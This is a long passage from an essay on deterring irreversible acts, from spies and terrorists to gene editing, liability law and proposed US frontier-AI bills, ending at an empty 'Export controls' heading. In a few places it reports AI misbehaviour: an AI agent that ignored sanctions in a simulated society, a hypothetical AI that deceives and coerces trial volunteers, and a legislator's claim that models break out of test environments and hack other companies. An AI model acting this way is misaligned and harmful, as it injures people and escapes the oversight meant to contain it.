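In 1963, Martin Luther King Jr. argued from a jail in Birmingham, Alabama, that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and "with a willingness to accept the penalty". He believed that going to prison could arouse the conscience of the community. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. Accepting the legal consequences shows the majority that the protest is sincere. The threat of prison may not deter such a protester, because going to prison is part of the protest.

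But civil disobedience in this sense leaves the decision with the majority. People who sit down in front of a bulldozer are asking others to reconsider. Someone who releases a gene drive and then calls the police has accepted the penalty, but has also removed the choice that a protest is supposed to influence. People who follow King and Rawls are therefore unlikely to commit an irreversible defection, so an enforcer who concentrates on open protesters is probably watching the wrong people.

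*What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) describes "devoted actors", whose identity has fused with their group's and who hold its values sacred, so they strongly resist compromising them. Atran, an anthropologist, argues that harsher consequences for violence are unlikely to dissuade them. Suicide bombers, for example, are willing to give up their lives and even their families.

Other people have already decided to die, so they do not fear punishment. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane, with 150 people on board, into a mountain in the French Alps. He had no political cause but had a history of severe depression. Doctors had signed him off work, but nobody had told the airline. An actor can also be indifferent to punishment without being in despair. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports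 that in a simulated society, sanctions did not change the behaviour of the main offending AI agent, though its prompt had encouraged it to offend.

An altruist who is sure of a calculation may badly want to live and stay free but still go ahead, because one person's penalty hardly affects the total when the stakes are large enough. Unlike a devoted actor, this person accepts trade-offs and might change course if someone found a mistake in the numbers. Many defectors fit none of these descriptions because they seem to expect acclaim, as He Jiankui seemed to when he created the first gene-edited babies.

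| Actor | Signs an enforcer might notice | What might work better than a heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious law-breaker | Gives notice, uses their own name, waits for the police | A fair hearing for the grievance |
| Devoted member of a cause | Refuses any price, has close ties to others who feel the same | Influence from peers, concessions or threats that affect the cause |
| Person indifferent to survival | Talks of suicide, withdraws from friends, puts affairs in order | Medical care, loss of access to dangerous equipment |
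| Altruist sure of a calculation | Argues from numbers, dismisses colleagues' doubts | Evidence that the estimate is wrong, a realistic way to get permission |

These signs are informed guesses, and an enforcer will see most of them only in people who talk. They are also common among people who will never break a restraint. Many scientists, for example, argue from numbers and dismiss their colleagues' doubts.

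### The atomic spies

Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall were physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Each gave secrets to the Soviet Union, apparently without knowing about the other, and no court could undo the disclosures.

Fuchs was a German communist who fled from the Nazis to Britain. He began passing secrets in 1941, and in 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Hall arrived at Los Alamos at 18. In October 1944, at 19, he used his leave in New York to look for a Soviet contact. He later said he had thought an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

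Fuchs resembled the devoted member of a cause, while Hall was closer to the altruist with a calculation. Hall was also a good example of the unilateralist's curse, since other scientists also worried about what would happen after the war. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr feared a nuclear arms race and tried in 1944 to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union openly. They refused, and Bohr did not act on his own. In 1997 Hall wrote that he had been immature and far too sure of himself at 19, but he still thought he had been essentially right.

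Neither Fuchs nor Hall wanted to be a martyr. American law allowed the death penalty for wartime espionage, and both met their contacts in secret. British investigators began questioning Fuchs in December 1949, and he denied everything for several weeks before confessing. He reportedly expected to be executed until his lawyer told him that the maximum sentence was 14 years, because the Soviet Union had been an ally when he spied for it. He served nine years, moved to East Germany and went back to research. American codebreakers identified Hall from Soviet messages, but the government did not want to reveal this in court. Hall admitted nothing to the FBI in 1951, and the government never charged him.

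Their secrecy suggests that they cared about punishment, as the New Zealand farmers did. They accepted a risk of a terrible penalty, which is different from accepting the penalty itself. If they had been almost certain of being caught at the first meeting, they might have held back, if only because they could not have handed anything over.

They would have been hard to identify beforehand. Before the war, the British security service had received a report that Fuchs was a communist, but it came from a Nazi consulate, and officials cleared him for work on the bomb because the project needed him. Security officers at Los Alamos worried much more about the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, who had many communist friends. No solid evidence that Oppenheimer spied has ever emerged. Left-wing views were so common among the scientists that they did little to help predict who would pass secrets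 to the Soviet Union.

### Offers and threats over sacred values

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) found in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* that offering or threatening more to dissuade someone who values an act highly can make matters worse. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They counted a value as sacred if the respondent refused to give it up however great the benefit to their people. By this test, 46% of the settlers treated the land of Israel as sacred, about 80% of the refugees treated the right to return to their former homes as sacred, and 54% of the students treated both that right and Jerusalem as sacred.

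The researchers then randomly assigned each person one version of a hypothetical peace deal. Some settlers read that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. Others read the same deal with an added billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. The rest read the first deal with a different addition, that the Palestinians would give up their claim to the right of return, which is sacred to them. The refugees and students considered similar deals about their own sacred values.

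The added benefit reduced anger and support for violence among people who opposed a compromise but did not consider the issue sacred, and increased both among those who considered it sacred. One version offered a prosperous life free of war and terrorism instead of money, and it still made these settlers angrier.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. When the Palestinians also gave up something sacred, the odds of expressing intense support for violence fell by about three quarters among settlers who held the issue sacred. Among refugees, the odds of reporting joy at the news of a suicide attack roughly halved. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so their effect probably came from a sense that both sides were giving up something precious.

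None of this shows how many people would act. The deals were hypothetical, and some of the questions about violence asked respondents to predict what their own side would support, not what they would do themselves. Ginges and Atran note in later work that sacred causes usually move only a small segment of a population to violence.

Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, surveyed 146 Muslim men from Barcelona's Pakistani community while looking for supporters of violent jihad. Of these men, 51, or about a third, said that they were willing to fight and die on their own. A statement this common cannot be used to identify the very few who might attack someone.

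Ginges and colleagues tested offers but not penalties. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) also tested a threat in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*. They asked 1,418 Iranians about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear energy programmes. Some respondents read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others that the United Nations would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. The 14% of respondents for whom nuclear energy was a sacred value approved of the deal less, and expected more public anger about it, when it came with either money or a threat.

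This is weak evidence that threats backfire. Dehghani and colleagues combined the responses to the money and the threat because they did not differ significantly. Only 193 people held the value sacred, and the fall in approval was barely significant. A second experiment with 579 people, about nuclear weapons instead of energy, found no such effect. In the first experiment, the majority, who did not hold nuclear energy sacred, reacted much the same with or without the threat of sanctions.

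People can also resent a threat and still obey it. A driver who is furious about a speed camera usually slows down in front of it. The Iranians were judging a deal their government might accept, and none had to decide whether to break a rule and risk prison. The experiments give an enforcer good reason not to treat a sacred value as something for sale, but they do not show that the threat of prison would encourage someone to release an organism.

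Pressure from peers may work better. Hamid and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 of the Barcelona men while they rated their willingness to fight and die for various values. Areas associated with weighing costs were less active for sacred values than for others. One of these areas became active when the men were told that their community was less willing to fight than they were, at least among those sensitive to their peers' opinions. Hamid and colleagues take this as a sign that people may become more flexible about how they defend a value even if they never give it up. A scientist's closest colleagues may therefore be more useful to an enforcer than the police.

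Some practical offers can also still be useful when sacred values are at stake. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* examined 256 possible deals using representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians, and found 55 that both groups preferred to the status quo. The most popular included tangible benefits, such as freedom of movement. Majority support for a deal can make peace politically possible, but it does not prevent an irreversible act by the minority who would refuse the deal.

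### When punishment leads to more attacks

In *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) studied six British measures against Irish republican groups between 1969 and 1992. They used a statistical model of the time between actual attacks to estimate whether the risk of a new attack rose or fell after each measure.

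The risk rose after three of the six measures, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. One was internment, begun in 1971, under which the government detained nearly 2,000 suspects. Another was the policy of treating jailed republicans as ordinary criminals and making the local police responsible for security. The third was the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar in 1988. Two other measures had no clear effect.

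The risk fell only after Operation Motorman in July 1972, in which more than 30,000 troops retook areas of Belfast and Derry that the IRA had closed to the army. LaFree and colleagues count this as deterrence, but it was at least partly denial, since the IRA lost places where it could organise freely.

Internment may have failed for the same reason as sanctions that continue after a country complies, since the army arrested many people who had nothing to do with the IRA. The policy of treating prisoners as criminals provoked resistance because republicans who had accepted the risk of prison would not accept being labelled criminals. In 1981 ten republican prisoners starved themselves to death in a campaign to recover their special status. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence* similarly found that young Israeli Jews' support for violence had more to do with justice and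 meaning than with practical gain.

Comparing attacks before and after a measure cannot fully isolate its effect. Ten days before Motorman, IRA bombs killed nine people in Belfast. The group lost some of its supporters' sympathy as a result, which may have helped reduce the violence. The study also measures the risk of the next attack, not the outcome of the whole conflict. The IRA eventually ended its campaign in return for a political settlement, and two decades of British pressure probably contributed to that.

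This kind of backlash depends on a community that can supply new members. Nobody will replace a lone biologist who is arrested and has no followers. But if hundreds of people share the cause and already have the organism, a harsh sentence for the first release could encourage a second. The second release would matter less if the organism had already spread everywhere after the first.

### Deterring people who would die for a cause

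In *Deterring Terrorism* (2006), Trager and Zagorcheva argue that governments gave up too quickly on deterring terrorists. A large attack needs people to raise money, arrange visas and shelter the attackers, and many of them care more about their own lives and property than the attackers do. The planning for the attacks of 11 September 2001 began about five years earlier and passed through many stages at which the United States or its allies might have intervened. Critics of deterrence had instead pictured a suicide bomber moments before the explosion, when hardly anything could change the bomber's mind.

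It also takes less to deter people at an early stage, because a plot that may well fail offers a smaller expected gain, which a smaller penalty can outweigh. If a plot has a 5% chance of success when its members are recruiting and an 80% chance on the day of the attack, deterring them during recruitment takes one-sixteenth of the expected penalty needed on the day. This strengthens the case for punishing precursor acts. The argument is weaker for someone who can work alone and whose method is almost sure to succeed, such as a biologist with a breeding population of gene-drive mosquitoes.

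Trager and Zagorcheva suggest deterring people who would gladly die by threatening their cause instead of the people themselves. Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a Muslim rebel group in the southern Philippines that had opened its camps to foreign militants at Osama bin Laden's request. After the 2001 attacks, the American and Philippine governments threatened to have the group added to the American list of terrorist organisations, while the Philippine government negotiated with the group over its demand for more autonomy. In November 2002 the group promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and its regional ally Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence about other militants.

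The group had little stake in al-Qaida's global aims, so ending the cooperation required a smaller sacrifice than giving up its own struggle would have. For irreversible acts, too, it matters whether the act is itself the actor's main goal. A campaigner who wants regulators to approve gene drives generally might hold back from an illegal release that could discredit them all. Someone who cares only about releasing one organism has no larger goal that a threat could put at risk.

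An enforcer can give the actor part of what they want, then threaten to take it away. Trager and Zagorcheva stress that a concession deters only if the state can later withdraw it. For example, a regulator might let researchers test their mosquitoes in large outdoor cages, but warn that any unauthorised release would end the trial. The threat would stop working once the researchers had learned everything they needed from the trial.

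Losses to a cause people value can also change minds more generally. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found that warning non-religious Israelis of a concrete future threat to their country's democracy could change their attitudes to the conflict. The warning appealed to a value they already held and, according to the study, different arguments work on different audiences.

Trager and Zagorcheva accept that a state cannot deter a highly motivated group whose goals are exactly opposed to its own. They think only parts of al-Qaida fit this description. They also warn that a group may stop attacking for a while to prepare a larger attack. A quiet period might therefore reassure an enforcer while the danger is growing.

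Even successful deterrence of this kind may not last. Trager and Zagorcheva credit a 1996 agreement with keeping Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, from attacking targets inside Israel. A few months after their article appeared, Hezbollah was at war with Israel and firing rockets at Israeli towns. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Deterrence and Coercion of Non-State Actors* (2008) examined ten conflicts over two centuries, from the Barbary pirates to the Chechen separatists, and found that states had deterred the leaders of armed groups, but sometimes only for a limited time. No single method worked across the cases. The states had usually been trying to defeat these groups and arrived at deterrence by trial and error, which is a poor method when the act cannot be undone.

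### Rewarding people for holding back

An enforcer can also try to make holding back more attractive. Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, tested this idea using data on Israeli actions towards Palestinians, ranging from repressive to conciliatory. START, an American terrorism research consortium, reports that between 1987 and 2004, actions that rewarded abstaining from terrorism reduced it more than punishment did. Repression was associated with more attacks and conciliation with fewer, especially when the action affected Palestinians in general rather than only suspected militants. Attacks were lower in the month after a period of many conciliatory acts.

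The direction of cause is uncertain, because a government may find it easier to be conciliatory when it already expects less violence. Dugan and Chenoweth also do not suggest abandoning punishment. Part of their explanation is that a terrorist movement weakens when the civilians around it have reasons to stop supporting it. Losing that support would not stop someone like Fuchs or Hall, who needed hardly any.

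Rewards have other problems when the act is irreversible. An enforcer often does not know whom to reward, and paying people who threaten to break a restraint gives others a reason to make the same threat. General rewards, such as research money for every laboratory that accepts inspections, avoid both problems.

The sacred-value experiments suggest that the form of the reward matters too. Someone who believes they have a duty to release a gene drive against malaria could feel insulted if offered cash to wait. A faster safety review and money for bed nets might be more persuasive, because both would help the people the release was meant to save.

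## Choosing among liability, insurance and loss of reputation

Most of the organisations that could break a restraint are companies, universities and laboratories, which have money and reputations to lose. A community can threaten both without sending anyone to prison. Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, usually after a victim sues. Safety regulation sets rules in advance and penalises anyone who breaks them, whether or not harm follows.

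### Shavell's four considerations

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. Knowledge and running costs usually favour liability, while the chance that injurers could not pay or would not be sued favours regulation.

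A factory owner usually knows better than an official what a safer machine would cost and how much good it would do. Liability leaves the decision to the owner, who pays if it turns out badly. The people who build a gene drive also know more about it than a regulator does. But a community may forbid releases because nobody yet knows whether they are a good idea, and the builders' technical knowledge is not enough to decide that. A regulator who can see several teams' estimates may also judge better than the one team that goes ahead, because that team tends to be the one that most overestimates the benefits (the unilateralist's curse).

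Victims may not sue if the harm is thinly spread, appears decades later or has several possible causes. If a self-spreading organism slightly reduced harvests in thirty countries, few farmers would find a lawsuit worthwhile, and any who sued would have to prove that the organism, not the weather, caused their losses. People who are not yet born cannot sue, though they may bear most of the loss from an irreversible act.

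Liability's clearest advantage is its low enforcement cost. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell (2012) gives the example of a restaurant sprinkler system that costs $2,000 and reduces the long-term risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Suppose it costs $500 to check whether a restaurant has sprinklers. A regulator who checks every restaurant spends that amount on each one. A court checks only after a fire, which happens at 1% of the restaurants that comply, so its average cost is $5 per restaurant. Restaurants still install the sprinklers, because their expected liability without them is $4,000.

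The saving comes from waiting for a fire, which an enforcer must not do if even one fire would be too many. Inspection also costs little compared with the expected damage when few people could cause the harm. Inspecting five laboratories at $10 million each would cost $50 million, while a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage means $1 billion in expected damage. Shavell accepts that regulation may be better when injurers cannot pay or when it is hard to prove what caused the harm.

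### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose a firm has assets of $1 billion and its project has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm is judgment-proof for anything above its own assets, so it weighs an expected loss of only $10 million. It would refuse to buy a $200 million safety system that removed the danger, although the system would be worth $1 billion to society.

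The firm has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. A precaution that reduced the possible harm from $100 billion to $10 billion would be worth $900 million to society and nothing to the firm, which would be bankrupt either way.

In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) point out that this problem mainly affects small firms, whereas governments often regulate large corporations that have plenty of money and insurance. But some irreversible harms are greater than even a large corporation could pay for, and a corporation can also limit how much it stands to lose. A company with $50 billion could place the project in a subsidiary that owns $100 million. If the courts respected the separation, the company's expected loss would fall from $500 million to $1 million.

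### Insurance, bonds and owners' money

A government can require the firm to buy insurance for the whole $100 billion. A fair premium would be about $1 billion, and the firm would abandon the project if it was not worth the premium. An insurer that could observe the firm's precautions would charge less if the firm bought the safety system, so it would in effect become a private regulator with its own money at stake.

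However, insurers have to estimate the 1% risk, which they normally do from past claims. An insurer that put the risk at 0.1% would charge a tenth of the right price. If the insurer could not observe the firm's precautions, the firm would have little reason to pay for them once it had insurance. Insurers can also run out of money, so they limit what they cover. A policy capped at $10 billion would cost about $100 million. That premium would give the firm a much better incentive than it had before, but would still reflect only a tenth of the expected harm.

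The shortfall can be very large in nuclear power. Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima plant liable without limit and required it to hold 120 billion yen of cover. After the 2011 accident, the government later estimated the total cost at more than 20 trillion yen, over 160 times the required cover. The state took control of the company to keep it from collapsing.

A bond is money that a firm deposits before it starts and forfeits if something goes wrong. American coal companies must post bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. A bond stops a firm from avoiding payment by hiding its assets or dissolving itself. But the firm in the earlier example could deposit at most $1 billion, so a bond that it forfeits only after a disaster would leave its expected loss at $10 million.

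Bonds work better when a firm forfeits them for a precursor act, because nobody has to wait for the disaster or prove what caused it. If the firm would lose $500 million for any unauthorised experiment, and inspectors had a 50% chance of detecting one, its expected loss from running one would be $250 million.

Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay a proportionate share of any damages their company could not pay. If the owners had another $50 billion between them, the expected loss would rise to about $500 million, and they would have a strong reason to ask questions before investing. The rule would be hard to enforce against thousands of shareholders in many countries, and it would not apply to a government laboratory or someone working alone.

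### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts should hold AI developers liable for the risk of catastrophes that have not happened. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and the drug harms them. Ordinary damages would cover only their injuries. But the incident suggests that the developer released a system it could not control, and that the system might have done something far worse. Weil would add punitive damages for that wider risk.

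To make the developer bear the full risk, the extra damages would have to be

(probability of catastrophe × harm) / probability of a near miss

If there is a 1% chance of $100 billion in harm and a 10% chance of a near miss, the damages for a near miss come to $10 billion. A firm with $1 billion still could not pay them. Its expected loss would rise from $10 million to about $110 million, assuming the two events could not both happen. The proposal helps because a near miss is more likely than a catastrophe, but the firm still cannot lose more than it owns.

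American law is a serious obstacle to Weil's scheme. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation, and that a jury may not use them to punish harm to people outside the case. If the volunteers' injuries came to $10 million, Weil's award would be a thousand times that. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness, as Weil acknowledges, so the scheme would probably need new legislation.

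Other critics distrust the courts' judgement. The policy writer Dean Ball thinks lawsuits are too unpredictable a way to govern AI, and has proposed protecting developers from some of them if they submit to a private certifier. Schwartzstein and Shleifer model a similar problem with nuclear plants. If courts sometimes mistake safe designs for unsafe ones, companies with safe designs also risk heavy damages, and some never build. A regulator who classifies designs in advance can spare them that risk, which can be worthwhile even if the regulator sometimes makes mistakes. The damages Weil proposes would be much larger, which would magnify the effect of the courts' errors.

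Heavy damages might also encourage developers to hide their near misses. American aviation waives penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots promptly report, because the information is worth more than the fines. This objection is weaker when outsiders have been harmed, as in Weil's example, because they can report the harm themselves.

Near-miss damages also work only if there is a near miss. They could suit AI systems that misbehave in small ways before large ones, but they would do little to prevent the launch of a von Neumann probe, which may happen without warning.

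### Galle's case for acting beforehand

These repairs are all meant to make a future loss affect the firm's present decision. Galle (2015), in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, argues that governments should act at the start more often, for example by taxing the risky activity. The usual argument for waiting is that the government knows much more once the activity is over. Galle grants that this helps when firms differ, because a single tax would be too high for the safe ones and too low for the dangerous ones. But waiting can be prohibitively costly when the firms' owners have limited liability. In Galle's simulations, even modest information at the start greatly reduces the disadvantage of acting early. For example, a regulator who could not measure each laboratory's exact risk might still charge less to those with sealed buildings.

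Logue, in *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation*, replied that Galle was attacking a consensus that did not exist. Scholars agree that putting a price on harm is usually better than dictating firms' technology, because the government then needs to know only how much harm a firm does, not what every remedy costs. But they do not agree that the price should generally be imposed after the harm occurs. Pricing before the harm suits some conditions and pricing after it suits others, and many situations call for both.

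Logue identifies three main arguments in Galle's article: that firms may be unable to pay later, that people are short-sighted, and that a regulator can set several prices in advance. He thinks the last two weaken the case for liability less than Galle supposes. Insurers also set several prices when they classify customers by risk, so the third argument may even support liability if the law also requires insurance.

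Galle's argument is stronger for irreversible acts. The extra information available after the act can improve the calculation of damages but comes too late to prevent the loss. Logue's solution works only for harms that an insurer could pay for, which excludes the largest ones.

### When a bad reputation costs money

A firm can lose more money from damage to its reputation than from legal penalties. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. They attribute 36 cents of the extra loss to legal penalties and $2.71 to lost reputation.

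For pollution, by contrast, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found little or no sign of a separate loss from damaged reputation. They examined nearly 500 environmental violations by public companies, and share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties would explain.

The likely reason is that a company's reputation matters financially to the people who deal with it. Investors and lenders who have read false accounts will demand better terms next time, because they might be cheated again. People who live downstream of a factory often neither buy from it nor lend to it, so they have no terms to change. The factory's customers may disapprove, but its product is as good as before.

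People in the distant future are in a weaker position than those who live downstream, because they can neither trade with the company nor sue it. An enforcer should expect markets to punish harm to them only if people alive today act on their behalf. Some employees and customers will, but a government that wants to deter such harm should assume that most of the company's losses will come from the legal penalty.

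### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

Scientists depend more directly on the people whose disapproval they risk, since their colleagues decide who gets published, hired and funded. The biophysicist He Jiankui lost his colleagues' approval almost immediately when he announced, in November 2018, the birth in China of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. Nobody can remove the edits from every cell of the children's bodies, and the children may pass the edits on to their own children.

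Scientists around the world condemned him, and his university in Shenzhen dismissed him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The Chinese authorities also banned him from reproductive medicine for life.

His case is a poor test of whether such penalties deter, because he probably did not expect them. Since 2003, Chinese guidelines had forbidden using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but they set no clear penalty. He had hired a publicist and recorded videos to explain his work. The threat of lost reputation did not stop him either. Colleagues can punish a secret project only after someone reveals it, and although several American scientists knew what he was doing and some told him it was a mistake, apparently none alerted the authorities.

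The penalties may have deterred others. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov spoke in 2019 of creating more gene-edited babies, but then said he would wait for official approval. China made the practice a specific crime in 2021, with a sentence of up to seven years. In the six years after the verdict, nobody announced another such birth. Doubts about the technique's safety could also explain this. So could the lack of a strong medical reason to use it, since couples who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually select unaffected embryos.

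The professional penalty for He Jiankui has partly worn off. He left prison in April 2022, soon opened a laboratory in Beijing and raised money for gene therapy research. In 2024 he told a Japanese newspaper that he was editing human embryos again, but only discarded ones, for research. In 2025 professional societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on gene-edited births. Later that year an American start-up, Preventive, announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. A project that needs only a few willing scientists and investors can go ahead even if most scientists condemn it.

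### Prior approval and liability in the American AI bills

American legislators face the same choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

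Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. This would turn an informal practice into law. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released them widely only after the administration agreed in July.

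The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would use both prevention and punishment. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

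Shavell's considerations help show what each part could achieve. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and resident evaluators would narrow that gap in a way that a lawsuit years later could not. They could also examine a model while it was still inside the company, whereas a licence that applied only at release would miss one that escaped or did harm during development.

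Liability would help most with smaller harms, because even the richest developer could not pay the damages after a catastrophe. Jacobs complains that companies' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The victims of such an attack are easy to identify and have good reason to sue, and the developer can afford to pay. But ordinary damages would cover only the victim's loss, even if the same behaviour could have done much more harm, which is why Weil wants to add punitive damages.

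Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the third bill, the FRONTIER Act, and a separate liability measure, the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The FRONTIER Act originally included fines too, and the July version, which Trahan has since revised, set a maximum of $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Under that version, a violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, which is enough to make a company file its reports but probably not enough to stop one that expected to win a race for superintelligence.

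How well prior approval works depends on the people who do the checking. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests models, has a budget of $15 million, too little to assess them systematically. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the approval requirement in another proposed framework would bind only as far as CAISI could keep up with new releases. It adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories, the government might assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. This favours the SAFE AI Act's evaluators over the MONITOR Act's outside organisations, if Congress funds enough evaluators.

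The Institute for Security and Technology also warns that simply declaring developers liable for severe harm achieves little until someone turns that declaration into a workable standard. For example, a court applying the SAFE AI Act might have to decide whether a developer that gave its model only a general goal intended what the model did.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require the company to keep humans in meaningful control of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Damages could not have the same effect, because a company that expected such research to give it a permanent lead would also expect to be rich and hard to sue by the time damages were due. But most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government would have the emergency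 power to halt a model, but would have to notice the danger in time to use it.

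## Choosing which capability to deny

An enforcer who may notice a dangerous project too late to stop it can instead withhold something the project needs. But nobody can restrict everything that might contribute to an irreversible act, and a badly chosen restriction burdens harmless users while barely slowing the people it targets.

### Finding the input that matters most

The enforcer can begin by listing the known routes to the act and what each one requires. There are two main routes to a nuclear weapon. One is to make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel. The other is to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from less than 1% to about 90%. Closing a reactor leaves the uranium route open. But both routes must produce the fissile material that every nuclear weapon needs, which is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains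 the explosion.

The best input to deny is scarce, detectable, hard to replace and little used for good purposes. Few inputs meet all four conditions:

| Input | Scarce | Detectable | Hard to replace | Little used for good purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Yes | Yes in an inspected plant, poorly once hidden | Yes | Mostly, apart from some reactors |
| Centrifuges for enriching uranium | Less than they once were | Poorly in a small plant | Depends on the country's engineers | No, they also make fuel for power stations |
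| Knowledge of weapon design | No | Hardly at all | No, copies exist in many places | No, much of it is ordinary physics and engineering |

Fissile material is the best target for denial. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* calls it "the most essential ingredient for making a bomb", and *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015) notes that only a handful of countries have ever acquired the technology to produce it. Design knowledge is the worst target, because no government could recall all the textbooks a bomb designer can learn from. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible.

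It is much easier to deny a government fissile material before the material has been made. Iran stored its most highly enriched uranium in canisters about the size of a scuba tank, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026). Inspectors can count them in a declared store, but a government that wants to hide them can load them onto a few trucks. An enforcer who has failed to stop production may therefore need to deny something else, such as the equipment for turning the uranium into metal.

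The same procedure works for a gene drive. The instructions are easy to copy, and thousands of harmless laboratories use cages and breeding equipment, so it is better to restrict living colonies of altered mosquitoes. These are rare, take skill to create and are useful to very few people. A regulator could license every colony, but would have to do so before researchers begin sharing the insects, since anyone with a few could breed more.

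### Fewer successes and fewer attempts

Denying a capability reduces the risk because some actors cannot get what they need, so fewer attempts succeed. It also leads fewer people to try, since an attempt is less likely to succeed, an effect called deterrence by denial.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, compare the size of these effects in a model of attacks on financial institutions that use AI agents, which are programs that can take actions such as sending payments. An institution can deny capability by withdrawing an agent's permission to make payments, or by setting a trading limit that the agent cannot exceed. If c is the share of the dangerous capability that the institution removes, the rate of catastrophic attacks is proportional to

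(1 − c) × effort

and the attacker's effort is itself proportional to 1 − c. The rate is therefore proportional to (1 − c)². Removing half of the capability would halve the rate if the attacker kept trying as hard as before. But the attacker also halves its effort, so the rate falls to a quarter.

The two effects are equal because of Nagaraj and Lee's assumptions. The harm is instant and irreversible, so monitoring cannot interrupt it. The defences are public, so the attacker knows about them before deciding what to do. The attacker's expected gain grows in proportion to its effort, while its costs grow with the square of that effort. If costs grew with the cube instead, effort would fall more slowly, and removing half the capability would cut the rate to about 35% of its original level. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative, and estimating how real attackers respond remains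 an open problem.

These assumptions often fail for other irreversible acts. A secret control, such as the Stuxnet worm before Iran discovered it, cannot discourage anyone. A committed actor may keep trying however poor the odds become. A government that wants a bomb for its own protection may try harder after a setback, and if it doubles its effort after losing half its capability, the risk does not change.

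How long a denial lasts also depends on who owns the capability. A bank can permanently remove a permission from its own software, but a foreign government that loses its centrifuges can build more.

Nagaraj and Lee also find that institutions left to themselves invest too little in prevention, because each ignores the harm a breach would cause others. They recommend a compulsory minimum investment. Nuclear technology exports pose a similar problem, because the seller collects the whole profit but bears only part of the danger.

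### Export controls

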